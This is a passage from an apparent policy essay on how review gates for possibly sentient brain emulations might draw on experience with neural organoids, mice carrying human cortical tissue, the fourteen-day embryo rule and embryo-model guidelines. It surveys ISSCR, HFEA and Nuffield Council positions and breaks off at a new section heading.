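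The drawbacks of a ban depend on the model. Delaying the fly games until 2050 would matter little, but an emulated mouse might help scientists treat disease, and a ban would delay that by more than twenty years. Metzinger's proposal makes most sense for someone who thinks that the harm could be enormous and that committees will give in to pressure from developers. Someone who trusts committees more could get much of the same protection from a review that can reject projects.

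### How much the principles demand

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that Birch and Sebo avoid an implication of their own reasoning. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined capacity equals that of 10 trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population. Even if there is only a 10 percent chance that insects have that much, a citizens' panel with seats allotted in proportion to expected capacity would need about a hundred members speaking for insects for each one speaking for humans.

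Neither Birch nor Sebo recommends anything like this. Birch leaves the decision to human panels, which would never agree to demolish London to save its insects. Sebo thinks humans may one day have to devote most of their resources to other beings, but for now he advises only that we put ourselves first less often. Their two critics ask what in the principles justifies stopping there. One is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve the priority they usually get, while the other would rather give up or qualify any principle that leads to that conclusion.

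Birch can reply that his principles require people to take proportionate precautions against causing suffering, not to maximise the welfare of all sentient beings, and that destroying a city to protect ants isn't proportionate. This is a fair answer, but it depends on what "proportionate" means, and ordinary panels will probably interpret the word in favour of humans.

Sebo's replies are more practical, and they justify some priority for humans now. We know better how to help the people near us, we have special duties to some of them, and we have to look after ourselves to keep helping others. These reasons weaken as our knowledge and resources grow, which Sebo accepts.

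Both could also give up strict precaution and rely on ordinary averages. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of giving up 10 units to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 500. The average loss is only 5, so the trade makes sense only to someone who puts extra weight on avoiding the worst case. Dropping that extra weight would make the principles less demanding when the odds are tiny, but it wouldn't answer the argument about insects, which uses averages throughout.

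The objection is less damaging to a review gate than to a whole moral outlook, because a gate only requires people to ask before they proceed. But it does raise a consistency problem. An emulated fly is presumably no more likely to be sentient than a living one, and Britain requires no licence for experiments on living flies. If the gate were set at a one in 1,000 chance of sentience, a student might need approval to simulate one fly but not to injure a thousand living ones. A panel applying Birch's consistency test would have to explain this difference in treatment.

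Sebo probably gives the best explanation for regulating emulations while we neglect flies. He argues that people will find it much harder to consider the interests of AI systems fairly once their economies depend on them, as happened with farmed animals. If he is right, it makes sense to start regulating emulations early. This is a good argument for a light requirement such as registration, but a weak one for stopping hobbyists. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that caution can also mean protecting people's liberty until someone shows that they are likely to do harm, and they see no reason why caution about suffering should always take priority.

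### Organoids in a dish

Scientists who study neural organoids already have to consider possible sentience without a test for it. They guide human stem cells to organise themselves into small pieces of tissue that reproduce some features of a developing brain. The largest organoids contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, according to the Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*. Laboratories have kept some organoids alive for nearly two years, and can join several into an "assembloid" in which signals pass from one to the next.

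Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, warns in Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* that twenty joined organoids could be about the size of a mouse brain. He says we regulate research that hurts mice, but nobody regulates organoids. His comparison slightly overstates the number of neurons, since twenty of the largest organoids would have 20 to 40 million and a mouse has about 70 million. Most assembloids (joined organoids) today combine only two to four types of organoid.

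The main international guidelines, from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), sort research into work that scientists need only report, work that requires specialised review, and work that nobody should do. Under the 2021 version, scientists need only report work on organoids kept in a dish, however complex. Live Science's *Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain* quotes the society's reason: no biological evidence so far suggested that such tissue was conscious or felt pain.

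In WBHM's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease*, Insoo Hyun, who chaired the subcommittee on organoids, describes its attitude as "wait and see". The neuroscientist Alysson Muotri told Live Science that the guidelines were too conservative and that a multidisciplinary team should revise them. His criticism is somewhat more credible because he founded a company that develops brain organoids and might well lose money under stricter rules.

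Neuroscientists have good reasons to think that present organoids don't suffer. The Asilomar Conference report mentions that organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that seem essential to consciousness in mammals. Organoids that haven't been transplanted also have no senses and no body to regulate. But the ISSCR's reasoning makes review wait for evidence of consciousness, and without an accepted test, nobody can say what that evidence would look like.

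Birch and the philosopher Heather Browning argued in 2021 for a precautionary approach to organoids, in which officials act on credible markers of sentience without waiting for certainty. *The Edge of Sentience* gives a specific marker, a functioning brainstem or an artificial equivalent. The brainstem controls wakefulness, and some theorists trace the most basic feelings to it and nearby structures.

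An inspector could check much of this from laboratory records, which show what kinds of brain tissue a team has grown. Deciding what counts as an "artificial equivalent" would take expert judgement. The marker also conflicts with the most common reason for thinking organoids safe. If a team grew a working brainstem with no cortex attached, Birch would call it a sentience candidate, but someone who thinks consciousness requires links between thalamus and cortex would see no cause for concern.

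Under the same marker, the mouse simulation on the Fugaku supercomputer would need no review if officials judged it as brain tissue, because it covers only the cortex and has no brainstem. If they judged it as an AI system, they would look for a workspace or something similar, and might find it. The drafter would have to say which test applies to software that copies part of a brain.

### What the Asilomar meeting recommended

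Greely and the neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca organised the Asilomar meeting in California in November 2025, and the Dana Foundation published the meeting's report on 3 September 2026. Participants suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that show signs of sentience, and watching for features such as sustained rhythmic activity. They also proposed "review triggers", combinations of size, complexity or function that would make ethical review compulsory.

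The report doesn't endorse any trigger. It leaves the thresholds, and what should happen when they are crossed, to a separate academic discussion, and recommends that work on practical guidelines not wait for that discussion. The first draft of the guidelines should help reviewers decide about transplants into animals, consent from cell donors, misuse, public communication and medical treatments. The list doesn't include the possible suffering of an organoid in a dish.

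The participants didn't lack expertise, since they included Stanislas Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist. They wanted oversight with a "light touch", and the report warns against prohibiting research on the basis of speculation. That worry is reasonable because families affected by severe brain disorders hope for treatments from this work. But a trigger that only required review wouldn't prohibit anything, and the report sets no deadline for proposing one.

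One participating group noted that nobody knows how much organoid research is under way, because no central record exists. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) recommends that research institutions log every project and update the entry if plans change, and that biobanks, funders and regulators discuss how to collect the data centrally. Officials could enforce a duty to log projects without any theory of consciousness, and a regulator of emulations would need the same information before deciding where to set a review gate.

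### Mice with human cortical tissue

On 16 September 2026 Pașca's team published an experiment in *Nature* that raised the question in living animals. Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'* explains the problem the team was trying to solve. Human brain cells mature about twenty times more slowly than a rodent's, so when researchers transplant them into an ordinary rodent brain, the animal's own cells fill the space first.

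The team therefore genetically altered mice so that most of the cortex and hippocampus, a region important for memory, never formed. Qubit's *Emberi agyszövettel élő egereket hoztak létre a Stanford kutatói* (2026) reports that these "apallial" mice grew up with 2 percent of the normal amount of cortical tissue. They moved much like other mice but couldn't remember which arms of a maze they had already visited.

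When other apallial mice were two days old, the researchers placed human organoids in the empty space. Three months later, more than 90 percent of the cortical tissue in these "xenocortical" mice was human. The mice did better than chance on the memory test, so the human tissue apparently contributed to their abilities. Five hours of low oxygen badly damaged the human tissue and the animals' balance but had no detectable effect on ordinary mice. The team hopes to use that difference to study cerebral palsy.

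The researchers looked for signs of suffering, and Lavazza (2026) describes the results in *When sentience becomes a moving target*. Xenocortical mice pulled away from heat and touch about as readily as apallial and ordinary mice. But they spent less time in the centre of a darkened chamber than either other group, and stood on their hind legs less often than ordinary mice. Researchers usually treat both behaviours as possible signs of anxiety.

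Neither result shows how the animals feel. A mouse can pull its paw away by reflex without feeling pain, and it might avoid the centre of a chamber because its coordination is poor. The team gave the mice extra food, anaesthesia and pain relief, and weaned them late. It also killed most of the littermates with a normal cortex so that they wouldn't compete for resources, and Lavazza thinks reviewers should count those deaths among the experiment's harms.

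His main argument is that reviewers can't treat sentience here as a fixed property of the species, because it may change as the animal develops and the human tissue matures. The mouse might come to suffer more, lose the usual ways of showing its suffering, or have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret. In each case, an inspector who relies on the ordinary signs of distress could underestimate the harm.

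Lavazza doesn't claim that any of this has happened, and he accepts that nothing so far suggests human-like abilities. He wants committees to reassess the animals at intervals fixed in advance, and to be able to pause or stop the work if the usual behavioural signs become unreliable. This seems right, but it gives committees no measure of when the signs have become unreliable, since they would be using behaviour to check whether behaviour still means what it used to.

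Pașca proposes a much simpler limit. Qubit quotes him as calling the same experiment in a primate a clear red line. He isn't worried about human-like awareness in the mice, because their brains are small and they are only distantly related to us. His limit would be easy to enforce, since officials can easily check whether an animal is a primate. However, it mainly protects the boundary between human and animal minds, and mice can suffer without having human-like minds.

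An emulation's behaviour could mislead reviewers more easily than that of these mice if a separate controller did the walking, as in Eon's fly. An emulation could also change faster. A team could win approval for a mouse model and add a missing brain region the following week, so approval would have to cover a particular version, with a fresh review after major changes. The drafter would have to define "major", perhaps by listing countable changes, such as a new region or a 10% increase in neurons.

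### Whether reviewers can apply such a limit

The reviewers of the Stanford mice could act under uncertainty because committees already oversee experiments on mice, a mouse's normal behaviour is well known, and the team could compare three groups of animals. Nobody had to estimate the probability that a xenocortical mouse is sentient. Reviewers of an organoid in a dish have no behaviour to watch and no healthy version to compare it with, and the ISSCR guidelines don't require this review.

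A faithful emulation of a mouse would fall between the two. Reviewers could borrow the rules for living mice once they had decided to treat the emulation as something that might suffer. The organoid committees haven't managed to devise a test for making that decision.

British organisations are now trying to agree on how to recognise sentience in neural organoids. In 2024 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics asked in *Neural Organoids in Research* which "hallmarks" might show that an organoid is conscious. Two years later the Council was still recommending that research bodies agree on what sentience means in an organoid and which features might indicate it. Participants at a July meeting agreed to set up an alliance to do this (British Neuroscience Association, 2026), and the Council announced it on 29 October in *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026). Its members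 include the Human Tissue Authority and the government unit that regulates animal experiments.

The alliance will also consider organoids connected to computers, so its definition of sentience could help someone draft a review gate for emulations. It plans to produce best-practice guidance, which laboratories could decline to follow. If it agrees on a list of features, inspectors could check for them without agreeing on a theory of consciousness. Until then, a law requiring review for any organoid or emulation with "a realistic possibility of sentience" would leave each committee to write its own list.

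## What happened when embryo research reached the limit

The British alliance on organoids is still looking for features on which to base a limit. Embryo researchers have had a limit, the fourteen-day rule, since the 1980s. For about thirty years it barely restricted their work, because no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive for two weeks. In 2016 two laboratories came close, and the rule began to stop experiments that researchers could otherwise have done.

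### The experiments of 2016

Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's laboratory at the University of Cambridge had spent years growing mouse embryos through the stage at which they would normally implant in the womb. As *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days* (2017) explains, the researchers removed each embryo's outer coat and let the embryo attach to a dish. They also found that mouse embryos could organise themselves while floating freely, so this self-organisation didn't depend on contact with a womb. The team then adapted the method to human embryos and taught it to Alessia Deglincerti, who worked in Ali Brivanlou's laboratory at Rockefeller University in New York, so that a second group could try it independently.

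Both groups kept human embryos alive for twelve to thirteen days and then ended the experiments. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis points out that they cited different authorities for stopping. The British team cited the law. No American law set a time limit, so the Rockefeller team cited the ISSCR's guidelines, which then prohibited growing embryos past fourteen days.

The limit therefore held even where breaking it was legal. Its simplicity probably helped, since each team knew in advance when to stop and anyone who read the results could check that it had. But stopping now limited what researchers could learn. Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues (2021), in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, mention a yolk-sac tissue in human embryos that nobody could have predicted from mice, and there might be more such surprises in the third week. Technique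 was no longer an obvious obstacle, because other laboratories had grown monkey embryos for up to twenty days by 2019, according to *A framework for the responsible reform of the 14-day rule* (2022).

*How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (2018) describes the rule as having become too restrictive, because it could stop valuable research on embryos, but also not restrictive enough, because scientists might be able to grow something very similar that it didn't cover. The people who write guidelines soon faced both problems.

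### What the ISSCR changed in 2021

In 2016 the ISSCR sorted research into three categories: exempt from specialised review, allowed after specialised review, and prohibited. It put growing embryos past fourteen days in category 3, prohibited research. On 26 May 2021 the society published new guidelines with five categories.

| Category in 2021 | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | No specialised review | Routine work with stem cell lines |
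| 1B | Researchers report the work, normally without further review | Models of only part of an embryo |
| 2 | Specialised scientific and ethical review | Growing embryos for up to fourteen days |
| 3A | Not allowed for now | Using eggs or sperm made from stem cells to start a pregnancy |
| 3B | Prohibited | Putting an embryo model into a womb |

The guidelines don't list growing embryos past fourteen days as an example in any of their five categories. Sheetal Soni and Baylis noticed this in The Hastings Center's *Human Embryo Research Beyond 14 Days?* (2021) and complained that it left scientists with little guidance. Clark and colleagues, who drafted this part of the guidelines, explain that they intended national academies, scientific societies, funders and regulators to lead public discussions first. If those discussions produce broad public support in a country, and its laws and policies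 allow the research, a specialised committee may consider a project under category 2. The committee has to decide whether the scientific aim justifies growing the embryos for longer, and make sure that the team uses as few embryos as possible.

Scientific American's *Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body* reported that case-by-case review had replaced the limit. That accurately describes the committee's task, but under the guidelines a committee could not begin its review until the public supported the research and the law allowed it.

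Clark and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Scientists know very little about human development between the second and fourth weeks, when many pregnancies fail. Some heart malformations and neural tube defects also begin early, and tracing how they arise could require growing embryos for 26 to 30 days. Research on human embryos might replace some experiments on monkeys. Donated embryos are also nearly always left over from IVF, so clinics would otherwise destroy them.

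Some members of the drafting group wanted to keep the rule for now. They argued that researchers had only just become able to study the second week and had plenty to learn from it. They also thought scientists should tell the public what the original compromise had achieved before asking to change it. Most of the group favoured a longer limit, and after fourteen months of discussion every member agreed to remove the ban.

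The ISSCR revises its guidelines about every five years, and the group acted in 2021 partly because it didn't want to wait for the next revision to start a public discussion. That was a good reason to call for a discussion, but not to remove the ban before the discussion had taken place.

Soni and Baylis also point out that the task force included some of the scientists behind the 2016 experiments. Brivanlou was one of them, and his laboratory had stopped at day thirteen because of the guideline he was now helping to rewrite. The Warnock committee had also relied on a working embryologist, Anne McLaren, but she was one of sixteen members, and most of the others came from outside science.

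### No end point and no consultation

The new guidelines set no later limit. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Dropping Limits, Pushing Envelopes* (2021) quotes Hank Greely, who otherwise praised the guidelines, asking whether researchers could now grow embryos to 20 or 24 weeks. Robin Lovell-Badge, the stem-cell biologist who chaired the task force, replied that setting a new limit would be "difficult and a little pointless". He told Scientific American that he expected review to get tougher the longer a team wanted to grow an embryo.

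His reply doesn't answer Greely, though it probably describes how a sensible committee would behave. Nobody expected a committee to approve 24 weeks in 2021, but without an upper limit, a committee has to find its own reason for refusing each request, and the applicant can dispute that reason.

Other critics objected that the ISSCR hadn't consulted the public. Kirstin Matthews, a policy scholar at Rice University, told Scientific American that it should have, given how closely people follow embryo research. The embryologist Daniel Brison warned that scientists would seem to be changing the rule simply because they could now go further. Baylis thought there was no legitimate reason to drop the rule before a consultation that might have endorsed the limit or even shortened it.

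Lovell-Badge acknowledged that the task force had held no public consultation, partly because of the cost and time. He added that an international consultation would have produced different answers in different countries, and that the ISSCR couldn't run one that large.

This explains why the ISSCR didn't consult the whole world, but not the order of events, because it could have kept the ban as the default and invited each country to lift it once its public agreed. The 2021 guidelines also ask for public support first, but the two approaches differ in a country with no law on the subject, because the guidelines don't say who decides whether the public supports the research. The Center for Genetics and Society cites a journalist's suggestion that an American team could find private money, hold some sort of public discussion, and get approval from its own institution. "Broad public support"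 is a reasonable condition, but it can't be applied until someone specifies how to measure it and who measures it.

### A guideline and a statute

The ISSCR is a membership organisation and can't change any country's law. The Hastings Center cites a survey of 22 leading research countries. Seventeen permitted research on human embryos, and 12 of those had a fourteen-day limit in law or guidelines. BioNews reported that the 2021 revision changed nothing in Britain, because only Parliament can amend the Act.

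The revision mattered more in the United States. Congress forbids federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but researchers with private or state money face no national time limit. The bioethicist Josephine Johnston told Scientific American that American review committees and private funders often rely on the ISSCR guidelines instead. The revision removed the obstacle that the Rockefeller team had cited, but older guidelines from the US National Academies also contained the fourteen-day limit.

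The ISSCR's ban lasted five years after it first stopped an experiment, while the British ban is still in force after ten. These are only two cases, but the difference is easy to explain. Scientists wrote the ISSCR guideline and could revise it themselves when it began to hold up work they considered valuable, but they have to persuade Parliament to revise the Act. Lovell-Badge sees this as a weakness of legislation, and the Center for Genetics and Society quotes him calling legal bans "more vulnerable to dogma or instinct rather than evidence". He may be right that a ban can outlive its reasons, but people who support a limit because they distrust researchers' judgement will want one that researchers can't change.

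This matters for emulation because developers are likely to write the first rules. If Eon Systems' planned fidelity framework became a guideline with a neuron limit, developers would probably respect the limit while their models were too small to reach it. The evidence from embryo research suggests that once their models could reach it, some would still respect it for a while and then revise it.

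### Britain considers twenty-eight days

In late 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament let researchers apply, project by project, to keep embryos for up to 28 days. BioNews (2024) reports that the HFEA saw evidence of public support for an extension if officials regulated the research robustly. This proposal avoids Greely's objection because a committee would judge each application but could not let researchers keep embryos beyond 28 days.

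Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, confirmed that to extend the limit, Parliament would have to change or remove the Act's reference to the primitive streak as well as change the number of days. If Parliament only replaced "fourteen" with "twenty-eight", the ban would still start when the streak appeared, at about day fifteen. Researchers would gain about a day, and inspectors would have to examine embryos for the streak instead of counting days.

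An emulation law would have the same problem if it banned a feature and treated any model above a certain number of neurons as having it. Raising the number wouldn't lift the ban on a smaller model that visibly had the feature.

The evidence of public support came partly from a 2023 public dialogue, which suggested that people were fairly open to an extension but recommended talking to more people, from different communities. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began a larger review in 2025 with money from the Wellcome Trust. Its *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) describes how it approached the public. First, 135 people took part in "community conversations", including people whom medical research often overlooks and people with relevant personal experience. Then over 100 others, chosen to reflect the British population, joined a citizens' summit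 that began in February 2026. Each spent 25 hours in six sessions over about two months, four online and two in person.

The summit's participants learned about embryos, the law and alternatives such as embryo models before they discussed what should change. They also listened to fictional scenes set in a future with different rules. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* now makes nine of these scenes, covering three possible policies, available to anyone. In one, a father and daughter disagree about embryo research and their Christian faith.

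The Warnock committee had counted letters, which came only from people who felt strongly enough to write. A representative sample whose members spend 25 hours on the question is a much better guide to what the public would think if it knew the facts. The summit was also similar to the citizens' panels Birch proposes for sentience, though a little smaller. It took about two months to discuss one number in one law, which supports using such panels for whole classes of emulations rather than single projects.

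In *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics promised the review's final report for mid-2026, but the report seems to be late. In June 2026 the Council still described the review as under way, and by early December it had apparently published neither the report nor the summit's conclusions. The summit therefore can't yet count as evidence for or against a 28-day limit.

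British law remains as it was. PoliticsHome notes that Parliament has updated the Act only once in 35 years. On 4 June 2026, Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, led a House of Lords debate on whether fertility law was still adequate. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* (2026) describes speeches about patients' consent and about clinics that sell unproven extra treatments. Peers who want to reform the Act have many other problems to fix, so embryo researchers may have to wait for a bill that covers all of them.

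### The Netherlands keeps the number

Dutch legislators relaxed a different restriction on 10 November 2026, when the Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research (Infobae, 2026). The lower house had passed the bill 90 to 59 the previous December. Until the Senate vote, Dutch researchers could use only embryos left over from IVF, which had developed too far to be used to study the first hours after fertilisation.

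The new law bans keeping these embryos for more than fourteen days or placing them in a womb. Opponents, like four members of the Warnock majority before them, objected to creating human life in order to destroy it. The fourteen-day limit may have made the bill easier to pass, since supporters could describe it as strict. It also did little to restrict the research they wanted, which takes place in the first few days.

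The vote shows that a fixed limit can last even as science advances. Ten years after the rule first stopped an experiment, a parliament that was loosening its embryo law chose to keep the fourteen-day limit. But a limit on how long embryos can be grown couldn't settle whether scientists should create the embryos at all. An emulation law would similarly need separate rules for copying a new brain and for running a copy that already exists.

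### Embryos that never had a first day

Scientists also found a way past the limit without a change in the law, by growing embryo models from stem cells. These structures resemble embryos but don't come from fertilisation. *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (2026) lists other differences that may matter to people: the models come from donated cells, have no intended parents, and aren't meant for pregnancy. In 2021 Clark and colleagues judged that most legislation wouldn't treat them as equivalent to embryos.

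The models improved quickly. In 2023 several teams grew human stem cells into structures resembling embryos that had already implanted. One team, led by Jacob Hanna at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, reported models that looked like fourteen-day embryos after about eight days in culture. If the legal limit had been applied to days in culture, these models would have had about six days left, although they already looked like embryos at the limit.

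In *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models*, Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues (2026) explain that a simple count of days won't work as a limit because a model's age is a poor guide to its stage of development. Models can skip stages, including fertilisation and implantation, and they don't all develop at a predictable speed. Some contain only part of an embryo, so one tissue may be far advanced while others never form.

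The ISSCR first divided the models into two kinds. "Integrated" models contained both the cells that form the embryo and the supporting tissues around it, such as those that form the placenta. "Non-integrated" models represented only some parts. In 2021 the ISSCR put integrated models in category 2, where they needed specialised review but had no fourteen-day limit. Researchers were supposed to grow them only for as long as their scientific aim required. It put non-integrated models in category 1B, so researchers normally only had to report them.

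The supporting tissues were a proxy for a model's ability to keep developing, because an embryo can't survive for long without them. The proxy proved unreliable. *Stem cell-based embryo models* (2025), by a later ISSCR working group, reports that researchers had found unexpected ways to build complex models without all the main supporting tissues. A British code of practice had already rejected the distinction between integrated and non-integrated models in 2024. According to BioNews, the code said that some models scientists usually called non-integrated had developed complex features.

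Clark and colleagues might have foreseen this in 2021, because they expected partial (non-integrated) models to reproduce events such as the laying down of the body axis, which in an embryo happens after the primitive streak appears. Under their scheme, a team studying those events in a partial model only had to report the work, while a team using a real embryo had to stop before they occurred. They accepted this because a partial model couldn't become a person. But if a partial model can form nervous tissue, its inability to become a person doesn't show that it can't suffer.

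The proxy can fail without anyone cheating. Researchers had ordinary scientific reasons to build simpler models, and some of those models developed further than expected. Drafters who guard only against deliberate evasion would miss this. Emulation teams might leave out the cerebellum because it contains most of a brain's neurons and would take a lot of computing power to run. Their models would then fall outside any gate that covered only complete brains.

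Embryo models have also increased the pressure to change the rule for embryos. Scientists offer them as substitutes for real embryos, but can check their accuracy only by comparing them with real ones. For a model of a three-week embryo, that means growing a real embryo for three weeks. The need for such comparisons was one reason for dropping the ban in 2021. Emulation research could face similar pressure, because a team that wants to show that its simplified mouse model is accurate may ask to run a more detailed one.

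### New rules for embryo models

In 2025 the ISSCR dropped its distinction, and *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines* (2026) describes the replacement. Every project that produces an organised, three-dimensional model of a human embryo now needs specialised review. The team has to justify using that model instead of a simpler one, and set a period of growth that ends at a stated developmental milestone. To grow the model for longer, the team needs another review. The guidelines prohibit putting a model in a human or animal womb, or growing one in an artificial system that could make it viable.

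These rules tie each limit to a stage of development. Warnock had avoided this because researchers might disagree about whether an embryo had reached the stage. Such disagreement is more likely with embryo models, since nobody has as much experience of how they normally develop. But the ISSCR couldn't set limits in days, and it partly reduced the risk of disputes by requiring teams to name the milestone before they start.

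Japan took a more permissive approach. *Regulating stem cell–based embryo model research in Japan* (2025) explains that the country's earlier rules treated embryonic stem cells differently from other stem cells, so the requirements for a model depended partly on which cells a team started with. The national guidelines now address the models directly. *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight* (Kamisato and Akutsu, 2026) reports that the 2026 revision treats current embryo models as distinct from embryos and regulates them fairly lightly. The revision prohibits using them for reproduction and leaves room for later changes.

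The Japanese position depends on the word "current". It is reasonable while the models are imperfect, but someone has to notice when they no longer are. An emulation law that exempted "current" fly models as too crude to suffer would need the same monitoring, and developers could greatly improve a crude model in an afternoon by downloading new data.

In Britain, the Nuffield Council wants legislation that clearly separates embryo models from embryos. According to a BioNews summary, its proposals would also ban transferring a model into a person or animal, and ban developing one that can feel pain or be aware. The last ban is a sentience threshold. It states the aim well, but leaves inspectors to work out which models have crossed it.

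### Regulating by morally relevant features

The British code and the 2025 ISSCR guidelines both call for oversight in proportion to a model's complexity. Moris and colleagues observe that neither explains how to measure complexity, so two committees could easily treat the same project differently. They propose five features for researchers to describe and committees to weigh. The table adds possible counterparts for brain emulation, which are inferred from their proposal but not part of it.

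| Feature | What researchers would explain about an embryo model | Possible counterpart in an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental stage | Where the experiment will end, and how they will check | The most complete version the team plans to run |
| Integration of organ systems | Which tissues will form and interact | Which brain regions the model contains and connects |
| Fetal potential | Whether the model could reach fetal stages, alone or with planned help | Whether the team could join its partial models into a whole brain |
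| Neural circuits | Whether circuits could form, and how the team will stop well short of pain | Whether the model includes working pain circuits |
| Public concern | Whether it may develop a beating heart, limbs or a face | Whether a simulated body limps or cries out |

Moris and colleagues review estimates of when a human fetus might first feel pain. Many scientists say 22 to 24 weeks, when the thalamus and cortex are connected. Others say 12 to 18 weeks, when the first projections from the thalamus reach tissue below the cortex. Some sensitivity to touch is present at about eight weeks. The latest estimate for pain is twice the earliest, and an embryo model may not develop on the same schedule as a fetus. Moris and colleagues therefore ask researchers, as a precaution, to design experiments that stop before a model could become sentient, unless they have very strong reasons to continue.

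Fetal potential is the most useful of the five for emulation. Moris and colleagues would assess a model together with what its makers intend to do with it. If a model lacks something it needs to develop further, but the team clearly plans to supply it, the committee should treat the model as strictly as one that already has it. In emulation, this would cover a company that builds a mouse cortex and a mouse brainstem as separate programs with a schedule for connecting them. Both programs would pass if reviewers considered each one only on its own.

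The fifth feature comes from public dialogues on embryo models in Britain and the Netherlands. Participants were excited about the research, but many wanted clearer regulation and a bigger public role in setting it. People may be disturbed by a model with a beating heart or the beginnings of a face, although neither shows that the model can feel anything. Moris and colleagues want committees to examine such models more closely without using public reactions to decide what is allowed. The same approach seems right for emulations. A virtual mouse that limps will upset people more than a file of voltages, even if the limp is only an animation and the voltages come from a faithful copy of a mouse's pain circuits.

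Moris and colleagues say they don't intend the five features as cut-off points or as a single scale for ranking models. Researchers propose their own end point, and the committee decides whether it is reasonable. The features would improve on "complexity" by giving committees a shared set of questions, but committees could still answer them differently. An official couldn't apply the features from a laboratory's records alone.

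Other scientists want to restore a fixed limit. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026), by Zernicka-Goetz, Lovell-Badge and others, proposes two levels of oversight for embryo models, based on a single fixed ethical limit. Lovell-Badge had dismissed a new limit for embryos in 2021. The two positions are compatible, but his support suggests that a fixed limit still appeals to scientists who have seen case-by-case review up close. The proposal's stated aim is to avoid restrictions that could stall the field for decades, so its supporters see a clear limit as a way to protect research as well as constrain it.

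### What counts as an emulation

The rule did not cover embryo models because the law defined embryos mostly by how they are made. Parliament had already faced this problem when cloning produced embryos without combining egg and sperm. An emulation law could have the same gap if it defined an emulation as a copy of a particular animal's brain.

A team that wants a working model of a mouse brain could try three approaches. It could slice up a single mouse's brain, trace its wiring and copy it. It could assemble a typical mouse brain from databases, as the builders of the Fugaku cortex did. Or it could train a large network until its internal activity matches recordings from many mice. Only the first approach copies a particular brain, but if all three produce models with similar neurons, connections and pain circuits, a gate meant to prevent suffering should cover them all.

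People can reasonably disagree about whether origin matters for embryos. BMJ's *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences* (2026) argues that it is wrong to treat embryo-like entities as "morally lighter simply because they are models". Using a model avoids the ethical problem if the model lacks whatever matters morally about an embryo, but a successful model may bring the problem back. An opponent can reply that part of an embryo's value comes from its place in somebody's plans for a family, or from what it symbolises, and that a model has neither. Moris and colleagues call this extrinsic value, as opposed to the value something has because of its own properties.

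That reply is weak when applied to emulation. If a model can suffer, its suffering is just as bad whether the developers built it from a database or from a single mouse. Origin still matters as evidence, since a model copied from a real brain is more likely to have the structures that matter, but it would be a mistake to make origin a condition.

The word "aims" is another weak point, because a law covering models that aim to reproduce a nervous system would depend on what developers say they are doing. Embryo researchers have already shown how much a name can matter. The ISSCR discourages the term "synthetic embryo" and recommends "embryo model". It has good scientific reasons for this, since most of the structures can't develop as embryos do, but the preferred term also makes them sound less troubling.

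A drafter could avoid both words by covering any model that contains most of the cell types, regions and connections of an animal's brain, however its developers obtained them and whatever they call it. Inspectors could compare the model's files with published maps of that animal's brain. This would be fairly simple for the first two teams, because their models have identifiable neurons. The third team's network might have no units that correspond to particular cells, so inspectors would have to compare patterns of activity and decide how close a match must be to count.

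A definition broad enough to be sure of including the third team's network would also include many ordinary AI systems, some of which also have internal activity that partly resembles brain recordings. It would probably be better to leave that network out of the definition of an emulation and give it a separate gate, as the Nuffield Council proposes for embryo models. The two gates could use different measurements, but both would need to forbid the same treatment of anything that can suffer. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to prefer whichever kind of model had the weaker rule.

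## Deciding in advance how a limit may be changed

Whatever a gate measures, developers will eventually build a model that it stops, and they will ask officials to move the limit. The officials will have to decide whether new evidence justifies the change or whether they would just be giving in to pressure. Embryo researchers and their critics have argued about the same question since 2016, when laboratories first came close to the fourteen-day limit.

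A limit that is dropped as soon as researchers can exceed it never restricts what they do. The fourteen-day rule is open to this complaint. HFEA's discussion paper *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* (2022) says the limit was "in one sense theoretical" when Parliament introduced it, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. According to Blackshaw and Rodger's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (2021), Warnock warned in 2017 that critics would sound more convincing because people had raised the issue only once researchers could go further. She thought the limit should stay for the time being.

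But the man may have had no idea what his vow would cost. If he later needs a £60,000 van adapted for a wheelchair, he would be stubborn not to reconsider. Thompson takes a middle position in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*. He says that scientific possibility isn't enough reason to change the law, but it obliges us to ask whether we should change it.

One way to decide whether to change a limit is to ask whether its drafters would have chosen differently if they had known what we know now. By this test, new facts about embryos could justify a change, and so could drawbacks that the drafters overlooked. Laboratories' new ability to reach the limit does not justify a change alone, because the Warnock committee wanted a limit that would outlast such advances.

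The case for a longer limit does only moderately well on this test. Supporters of an extension cite hopes of understanding miscarriage and birth defects, but the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that these hopes already informed the committee's recommendations in 1984. The committee also discussed growing embryos outside the womb to observe their development. Evidence that a few more days would produce particular results could be new. A workshop that the Council held in 2017 found no significant grounds for expecting rapid progress from longer experiments, though the Council accepts that the scientific case may have improved since.

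### The argument over twenty-eight days

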